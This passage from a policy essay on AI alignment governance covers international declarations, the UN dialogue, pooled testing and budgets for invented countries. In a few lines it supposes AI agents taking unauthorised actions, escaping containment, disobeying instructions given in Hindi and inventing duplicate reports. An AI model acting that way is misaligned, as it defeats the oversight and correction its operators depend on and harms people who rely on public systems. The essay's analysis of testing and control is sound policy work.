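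| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Voluntary duties |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | Aims, chiefly inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | United States and 34 others | A preference for growth |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 countries took part | A forum |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries | A planned institution |

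The Bletchley Declaration allowed for different national approaches because countries' circumstances and legal frameworks vary. Kerry and colleagues note that China signed it but did not join the Seoul Declaration six months later.

The companies that made commitments in Seoul, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, went further than the governments. Each promised to publish a framework defining when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. These promises are the closest that developers in several countries have come to accepting a common minimum for alignment. But each company defines "intolerable" for itself, and no government can fine a company for breaking its promise.

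At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the main statement, which China and India signed. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Because the two governments had different objections, whether a government signed is a poor guide to whether it cares about safety.

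The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so most of it is ethics policy, but its treatment of companies is relevant to alignment. Each country may either apply the convention's principles directly to private firms or address the risks through other suitable measures. The drafters got a binding text by fixing the aims and leaving many of the duties open.

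#### The UN dialogue and its results

The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, but Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended.

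In September the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
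- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to work together.

Keeping AI systems under control is not among the four, even though the agenda covered safe AI and human oversight. Agreement on human rights also looks weak, because many delegations left the subject out of their statements. EJIL: Talk! considers universal access to AI a more promising basis for commitments and finds very little in the statements about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace and security. So far, the dialogue has been more useful for agreeing on what poorer countries lack than on what frontier developers must do.

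In its first report, presented at the same meeting, the UN's scientific panel found that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do. Its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. A shared account of the facts is a best-effort good, since one thorough assessment can serve every government. The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has authorised no further sessions.

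#### Rival clubs and a two-country channel

Meanwhile the two main host countries have been recruiting partners. At the Pax Silica summit in June, the American official Jacob Helberg said that governments should see AI as an "opportunity" rather than something for "restriction" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. People at the Brookings discussion described it as an exercise in optics, with no Western participants and few African ones. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, though it has little to lose by taking that position while the United States blocks the idea.

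Neither club has published a requirement to contain or test frontier models. If containment depends on the weakest effort among a few host countries, an agreement between the United States and China would help more than adding members to either club.

China and the US have reached some agreement on AI. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). At the November talks in Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). They still agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026),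 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

The incident channel could matter more for alignment than the military pledge. If a government learned within hours that a model had escaped, it could warn the operators of its power grid and hospitals, whatever it thought of the other country's laws. But each government would have to admit to accidents in its own companies' laboratories. China's one-page statement gives few details of what the two governments will share.

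## Programmes fitted to a country's capacity

Each government still has to work out what it can do towards the agreed aims with the people and money it has. It can vary its programme in four ways without giving up the aims:

- Tiers give countries with less capacity fewer duties, or more time to meet them.
- Pooling lets several countries pay for one test or one team.
- Reliance means accepting another country's evaluation instead of repeating it.
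- Functional equivalence means accepting different rules as equal because they achieve the same result.

A poor country will probably need several of these at once. Each can fail and leave people with less protection than the programme is meant to provide.

### Tiers that expire

A tiered agreement lists every duty once, then sets who must meet each one and by when. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, is a working model. It required rich countries to apply all its customs reforms immediately, while each developing country sorted the reforms into those it would apply immediately, those that needed more time, and those that needed both time and outside help. Because the country does the sorting, nobody has to guess its capacity from an index, and donors can see what help it wants.

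An alignment agreement could let each country phase in its commitments as its capacity allows. For example, a government might name a contact for AI incidents immediately, add safety terms to its purchasing contracts within two years, and test its ministries' AI systems once a donor has helped train the staff.

Countries allowed to comply later may never do so. The World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property gave the least developed countries until 2006 to comply, and members have since extended that deadline three times, most recently to July 2034. The delay may well have helped those countries, since strict patents mostly benefit foreign companies. An exemption from alignment duties, by contrast, harms the exempt country's own citizens, whose hospitals go on using untested systems. To keep this weaker protection from becoming permanent, each exemption should lapse on a fixed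 date unless the government explains publicly why it needs more time.

### Pooling money and tests

Pooling saves money because much of the cost of a test is in building it. Let F be the cost of building a test that every member needs, L the cost of adapting it to one country's languages and systems, and n the number of countries:

Separate tests: n × (F + L)

One pooled test: F + n × L

Suppose ten countries need a test that has a fixed cost of $1 million and a further cost of $50,000 for each country (all invented figures). Separate tests would cost $10.5 million in total, while a pooled test would cost $1.5 million because the countries would pay the fixed cost only once.

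Local adaptation is the easiest part to cut, because dropping it would save another $500,000 and the test would still produce a score. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, illustrates what that score would miss. A common benchmark for bias in language models covers nine characteristics, including age, religion and nationality, but not caste. Before Indian evaluators could use it, they had to check its questions by hand, translate them into seven languages, have people verify the translations and devise new measures. Another Indian group, Tattle Civic Tech, asked Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others to help write about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex crimes.

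Those examples concern bias and harmful content, but alignment tests could miss failures in the same way. An agent might reliably obey "do not submit this form" in English but submit the form when the instruction is in Hindi.

Small countries already pool regulators in other fields. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, for example, supervises the banks of eight island economies. In AI, the Alignment Project pools research money, and the United Nations is setting up a Global Fund for AI to give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. Dias wants the fund to treat testing as a core purpose. That would need to be in its rules, because a minister can get more publicity from opening a data centre than from hiring a team of testers. The rules could also reserve a share of the money for local adaptation, so that what gets tested doesn't depend on which languages the largest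 contributors speak.

### Relying on another country's evaluation

Rich countries use reliance too. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster route to approval for drugs already approved in places such as the EU, Japan or the United States. The British regulator takes the foreign regulator's assessment into account but can still refuse approval.

Before relying on a foreign evaluation of an AI model, an official has to check that it covered the same version, with the same tools and permissions. If a British institute tested a model that could only answer questions, an official can learn little from its report about an agent with access to a tax office's files. The tax office can instead use the institute's method to test its own agent. Britain's Inspect, Singapore's Project Moonshot and Anthropic's Petri are free testing tools. A ministry that tests Claude with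 Anthropic's tool would be wise to use another one as well.

Aviation shows how dependence can go wrong. Indonesia and Ethiopia, like most countries, relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and that regulator had left much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. China could act despite its own reliance on the American approval because it had kept the legal power to withdraw the aircraft and officials who could decide when to use it.

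A country that relies on others' AI testing institutes also relies on developers, because the institutes need developers to give them access to closed models. An institute can also stop publishing its research, as the American testing centre did. Such a country should therefore use at least two institutes where it can.

### Can documents show that different rules work equally well?

The EU has long experience of functional equivalence in data protection. It lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission finds "adequate". In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that adequate protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's, but that the laws need not be identical. The court also struck down an arrangement with the United States that the Commission had accepted since 2000, because the Commission had never properly established that American protection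 was good enough.

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) makes the broadest case for applying the idea to AI. The University of Cambridge study covers 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC (a forum of 21 Pacific economies), 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. A language model did the initial coding, and the researchers checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They then mapped the themes that each forum mentioned at least eight times.

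Ten themes, including digital transformation, gender equality, education and climate, passed that mark in all four forums. Five more, including cybersecurity and AI ethics, passed it in three. "AI risks", the theme closest to alignment, is in neither group.

Turobov and colleagues conclude that the forums share the same goals and differ only in their methods. To reduce bias, APEC favours trials under controlled conditions, ASEAN wants safeguards when a system is deployed, the African Union wants to close the social gaps behind the bias, and the G20 asks for more varied training data. The researchers write that "the safety outcome is the same" for all four approaches.

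Policy documents are good evidence of what governments say they want, but a claim about outcomes needs a measurement of outcomes, such as how often a lending system wrongly rejects women under each approach. The comparison on transparency is weaker still. ASEAN's guide recommends that people know when a system is making decisions about them, while the African Union text calls for AI that fits African culture and aspirations, and a person could easily get one without the other.

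On data, the study changes what "equivalent" means. It accepts that APEC's support for free data flows and the African Union's support for national control cannot fit into one framework, but calls the two policies equivalent because each solves its own members' problem. Both may be reasonable, but a regulator deciding whether to accept a foreign certificate needs to know whether the foreign rule solves the regulator's own problem.

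Turobov and colleagues reject the objection that diversity leads to a race to the bottom, arguing that the forums compete to build capacity. Their evidence is largely the forums' own commitments to responsible AI, which a government can make without enforcing anything. They argue more convincingly that a country without trained staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, however severe the penalty. They infer that rules combined with training can achieve higher compliance than strict rules on paper. This is plausible, but many of these countries have a wide implementation gap, so compliance cannot be assumed.

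The study is more useful as a guide to where countries might cooperate. It proposes a "lead-partner" model, in which the forum with the most experience of a subject develops standards and others adapt them. Some of the evidence of that experience is thin, though. ASEAN's example for agriculture is the use of AI on pig farms in one Thai province. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) again stresses that forums are aligning on how to apply AI to shared problems, which is closer to agreement on adopting AI than on controlling it.

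#### What would show equivalence

Suppose one country requires a clerk's approval for an AI agent's risky actions, and its neighbour requires software that blocks them. Both give the same agent the same 10,000 tasks, and the agent takes 12 unauthorised actions under the first rule and 13 under the second. These counts are too small to show that the rules work equally well. At the 95% confidence level, the software rule could allow as many as 11 more unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks than the clerk rule.

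The two governments should agree beforehand how large a difference in failure rates they would tolerate. If they chose five failures per 10,000 tasks, they would need a test about ten times as long. If each rule were tested on 100,000 tasks, with 130 failures under the software rule and 120 under the other, the software rule would be unlikely to be worse by more than about four failures per 10,000, so the governments could reasonably accept each other's rule.

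Most countries would lack the resources to do this for every duty. They could start with duties whose results are easy to compare, such as incident reporting, where they can check whether two forms collect the same facts.

### Five strategies from the Partnership on AI

Many governments have nobody who could run even the shorter test. Dias's brief is for them. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and concerns "AI assurance", the process of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. It offers five strategies:

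1. Decide what to check, using a national assessment of AI risks.
2. Choose how to check it, for instance through tests, audits or certification.
3. Build the capacity to check, including skills, computing power and funding.
4. Set criteria through binding rules, voluntary norms or technical standards.
5. Cooperate with richer countries, with other developing countries and through international bodies.

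Assurance is broader than alignment, so the first strategy largely determines whether the others help with alignment. A risk assessment that covers only discrimination and privacy will lead to tests for only those problems. Singapore's catalogue of tests, which Dias recommends as a starting point, lists alignment under "extreme risks". But alignment risks can also be ordinary, as with the pothole agent that invents duplicates.

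Where testing a system is too hard, Dias suggests checking the organisation behind it, for example against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This is a sensible first step for a ministry with no engineers. However, a company with excellent procedures can still have a misaligned agent, and the check is easy to mistake for a test of the system itself.

Computing power may be less of an obstacle to testing AI models than it seems. Dias puts the minimum for evaluating medium to large models at four to eight graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center argues that 2,000 such chips are far too few for Africa, given that Meta deployed about 350,000 in 2024. That is right for training frontier models, but 2,000 chips would be enough for 250 eight-chip testing set-ups, and the harder problem is getting testers access to the chips.

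Some obstacles would cost little to remove. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to use complicated encryption and training methods to comply with local and regional data protection laws when it tested AI safety. Dias thinks simply anonymising the data could have protected it equally well at a fraction of the cost. A parliament could allow anonymisation for safety tests without hiring anyone.

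The brief doesn't rank the five strategies by priority or give their total cost, and a country with half a million dollars can't pursue all five at once.

### Namibia starts from its own gaps

Namibia's research commission opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the institute is structured around four gaps identified in the country's own assessment.

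The assessment used UNESCO's readiness questionnaire. *Namibia*, by Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), who work for the commission, summarises the main obstacles the assessment identified: a lack of regulation and curated data, limited expertise and training, gaps in infrastructure, and low public awareness. They wrote before the institute opened, so their list may not match its four headings exactly. The infrastructure gaps are basic, as only 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools had an internet connection in 2023.

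A government task force had already recommended an AI institute in 2022, and Amugongo (2025) complained in *AI is more than a readiness assessment report* that the assessment largely repeated the task force's advice. Namibia had no national AI strategy in early 2026, but it has opened its office, whereas Ghana and Rwanda had not opened theirs by April.

Starting from a diagnosis is better than copying another country's institute, but the resulting institute may inherit the questionnaire's focus on ethics rather than model testing. The task force wanted the institute to coordinate research, encourage adoption, support new firms and develop expertise, none of which requires checking whether a ministry's chatbot stays within its permissions.

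Namibia could add this work at little cost. The research commission already regulates biotechnology, so it has some experience of assessing risky technology made by others. Two or three people at the institute could start with systems the government is about to buy.

### Three designs side by side

The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) observes that countries that make AI and countries that use AI made elsewhere have fundamentally different interests in regulation. Three invented countries show how those differences, and differences in wealth, could shape an alignment programme.

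Varen is a federation of 60 million people with several AI companies, including frontier developers, and a weak regulator. Tolmar has 10 million people, a good regulator and no frontier developers. Pellan is a low-income country of 15 million people that imports all its models.

| Tool | Varen (host) | Tolmar (rich importer) | Pellan (low-income importer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | National, open to foreign teams | National, through an international fund | None at first |
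| Testing | National for frontier models, states for hospitals and schools | One national team | One national team, shared with neighbours |
| Duties on developers | National law, which states can also enforce | National law on models sold there | Existing national laws on consumers, privacy and crime |
| Incident reporting | National office, with copies to states | National office | One national official |
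| Public purchasing | Every level | National template, which cities adapt | One central office for all ministries and districts |

The budgets below are illustrations, in millions of dollars a year, and not estimates for any real country.

| Tool | Varen | Tolmar | Pellan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Testing | 80 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Duties on developers | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Incident reporting | 6 | 2 | 0.1 |
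| Public purchasing | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 150 | 25 | 0.6 |

Pellan spends a third of its budget on purchasing, compared with less than 3% for Varen. Unlike Varen, Pellan cannot order a developer to change a model and can only refuse to buy it, so it should spend its money on deciding well which models to refuse.

| | Varen | Tolmar | Pellan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | Outside audits, tests in foreign languages | Computing time | Translators, a month of computing time |
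| Borrows | Methods from other institutes | Results of hacking and weapons tests | Test results, software and contract terms |
| First year | Passes a law on access and incident reports, hires testers | Signs agreements with two foreign institutes, writes contract terms | Names an incident contact, lists the systems in use, adopts contract terms |
| Second year | Inspects developers' logs, publishes test summaries | Leads one joint test, checks its ten riskiest public systems | Tests three public systems in local languages |

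#### Varen

Varen first needs a regulator, because its companies can already build models faster than its government can examine them. The law should give testers a right of access and cover models that developers use only in-house.

Other countries will rely on Varen's tests, so it should publish enough detail for them to judge whether a result applies to their own systems. It budgets for foreign testers because its companies sell in languages that few people in Varen speak. The main risk is that Varen is too lenient with companies that pay a lot of its taxes, which is another reason for importers not to rely on a single host.

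#### Tolmar

Even if Tolmar spent its entire $25 million on a small copy of Varen's institute, it could still have trouble getting early access to closed models. Its $10 million for testing, like the American centre's budget, would support about 11 technical staff. They would do better to specialise in one kind of testing that other institutes need, such as testing agents in public administration, and exchange the results for tests of hacking and weapons skills. Tolmar's law can set conditions for selling a model there, but a developer might leave. Tolmar would have more influence if it adopted the same conditions as its neighbours.

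#### Pellan

Eight staff at $40,000 each would cost Pellan $320,000 a year. Renting the most powerful processors on Google's cloud costs about $64,000 a month by Dias's figures, or $768,000 a year, which is more than Pellan's whole budget. After salaries and one month's rental, Pellan would have $216,000 for translators, access to commercial models and a share of a pooled test. The team would therefore prepare its tests on cheaper machines and run the largest tests together in the rented month.

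Pellan can start regulating AI before it passes an AI law. In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer authority fined Meta $220 million under existing laws for its handling of Nigerians' data. But Nigeria is a much larger market than Pellan, and even large markets can struggle to impose rules on technology companies. India told companies to seek approval before launching new AI tools, then dropped the requirement when the industry objected. Pellan is likely to have more success setting conditions on its own government's purchases.

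Paying nothing for alignment research is also reasonable, because Pellan would benefit from a breakthrough made elsewhere.

### Hard cases

#### A federation with uneven states

Suppose Varen's richest state employs 200 engineers and its poorest employs none. If each state tests the AI in its own hospitals, patients in the poorest state get the worst protection, which is the danger of tiers within a single country. The poorest state could rely on the richest state's tests, but Varen's developers may well have their headquarters in the richest state, whose officials might not want to embarrass them.

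A better answer is a shared team that the national government pays for and the smaller states direct. National rules on hospital AI could apply only where a state has no adequate rules of its own, as Canada's federal carbon price did. The poorest state then wouldn't have to write rules it can't enforce, and the richest could still set its own.

#### A small rich state

Tolmar spends $2.50 per person. At that rate, even a wealthy territory of 90,000 people would have $225,000, less than half of Pellan's budget. Such a territory should therefore start from Pellan's design rather than Tolmar's, and spend any extra money on outside testers.

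If a territory is a financial centre, its financial regulator could require banks to have their AI agents tested before the agents can move customers' money. The bank should pay for the test, but the regulator should choose the tester. A tester that the bank chooses has a reason to be lenient, because it will want the bank to hire it again.

A small population does not by itself determine what a country can do. Singapore has about six million people and leads international tests, though it also has strong universities and a government that has invested in the subject for years.

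#### A poor country that suddenly hosts large data centres

A foreign company builds a data centre in Pellan with 100,000 advanced chips and begins training a frontier model. If tiers depended only on national income, Pellan would be exempt from the strictest security duties when they mattered most. Containment is only as strong as the weakest effort, so security duties should apply wherever such training takes place, and the operator should pay for the checks. An annual fee of $10 per chip would raise $1 million, more than Pellan's entire alignment budget.

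Pellan has more bargaining power than usual because the company needs its land, electricity and permits. Pellan can make these conditional on outside security inspections, notice before any frontier training run, and a right to cut the power in an emergency. It has to set these conditions before construction starts, because once the data centre supplies a large share of tax revenue, the government will hesitate to cut its power.

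Pellan may also fear the company's home government. Dias notes that the EU's AI Act has provoked threats of tariffs, which most developing countries could not withstand. The home government can bind the company directly, and would also suffer if the model escaped. It should share responsibility for inspections, and Pellan should insist on seeing the results.

### Moving from one design to another

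Changes in what happens in a country, or in what its officials can do, are good reasons to change the design of its programme. A higher index rank should not prompt such a change, because the rank can rise when the index's weights change, even if the country has no more testers than before.

| Change | What the country should do |
|---|---|
| A developer plans to train a frontier model there | Apply a host country's security and reporting duties before training begins |
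| Its team can reproduce a foreign test | Take on tests of its own and share the results |
| It joins a bloc with a large market | Adopt the bloc's conditions for selling models |
| A foreign institute stops publishing | Find a second source, or pay into a pooled test |
| Its own testers leave | Return to reliance openly, with a date for review |

Reproducing a foreign test is a practical way to measure progress. Once a year, Pellan's team could rerun a foreign institute's published evaluation of a model with public weights and compare the results. If they match, the team is probably ready for harder work. If they don't, the comparison is still useful to both the team and the institute, because one of them has made a mistake.

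A country can also change its programme one tool at a time. Pellan would need Varen's security rules on the day its data centre opened, but it could keep borrowing Tolmar's contract terms for years.
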